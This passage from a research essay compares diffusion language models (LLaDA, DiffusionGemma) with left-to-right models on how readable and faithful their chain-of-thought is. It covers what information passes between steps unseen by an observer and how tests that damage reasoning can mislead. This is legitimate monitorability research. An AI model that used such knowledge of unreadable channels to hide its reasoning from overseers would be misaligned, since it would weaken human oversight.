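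*The Last Word Often Wins* also points out a flaw in tests that damage a finished chain of thought. The chain often ends by stating the answer, and the model tends to copy that statement instead of following the steps. The answer then stays the same even if the damaged steps originally produced it. Lanham and colleagues avoided much of this problem in a second test by inserting a mistake and having the model rewrite the reasoning that followed. The scrambling tests on DiffusionGemma could have the same flaw wherever the remaining reasoning stated the result.

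### The two kinds of model side by side

LLaDA and DiffusionGemma differ enough to need separate columns.

| | Left-to-right model | LLaDA | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable without tools | The text so far and the odds for the next token | The canvas and the odds for every masked position | The canvas, partly random tokens, and the odds for all its positions |
| Still open to revision | Nothing already written | Masked positions only | Every position on the current canvas |
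| Passed on unseen | Stored activations for all earlier tokens | Nothing between steps in its standard form | Self-conditioning vectors between steps, and stored activations for the prompt and finished canvases |
| What the order of tokens says about the order of reasoning | Little, because the activations may contain the answer before the reasoning exists | An answer written first can't depend on reasoning written later | An answer that appears first may still change as the reasoning fills in |

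The third row shows that a left-to-right model passes on a large amount of unreadable information, while LLaDA's next step starts only from words and masks. This is the opposite of the usual impression of which design hides more. In the carrot couplet, the line break looks the same as in any other poem, but its activations contain "rabbit" and later tokens can use them. Unlike DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors, these activations can't restart the computation from the first layer.

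The last row also depends on having the record of a run. An observer can sometimes use that record to prove that LLaDA's reasoning came too late to affect its answer. A record of tokens can't prove this for a left-to-right model that writes its reasoning before its answer, so researchers have to probe or interrupt the model.

Few studies compare diffusion and left-to-right models on equal terms. Trainin and colleagues closely matched their star-graph models, but these were small and trained on a single puzzle. Other studies compare a diffusion model with the left-to-right model it was converted from, including studies of circuits in Qwen and Dream, monitorability in DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4, and the transfer of probes between those two. In each case, the diffusion model has had further training, which could account for some of the differences.

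When Yu and colleagues tested models with the answer first, Dream, which is related to Qwen, had a smaller advantage over it than the unrelated LLaDA did. St Sauver compared LLaDA with LLaMA 3.1 8B, but matched them only roughly, by size. The studies of rhymes, pre-written answers and interrupted reasoning tested no diffusion models.

Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma would suit a direct test with couplets, because Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which Ma and Rui found a plan in use at the line break. Researchers could record how many words before the end of the line a probe can predict the rhyme in Gemma 4, and how many steps before the end of the run the rhyme appears among DiffusionGemma's top candidates. They could then swap the rhyme in both models to see whether the earlier words change to fit it.
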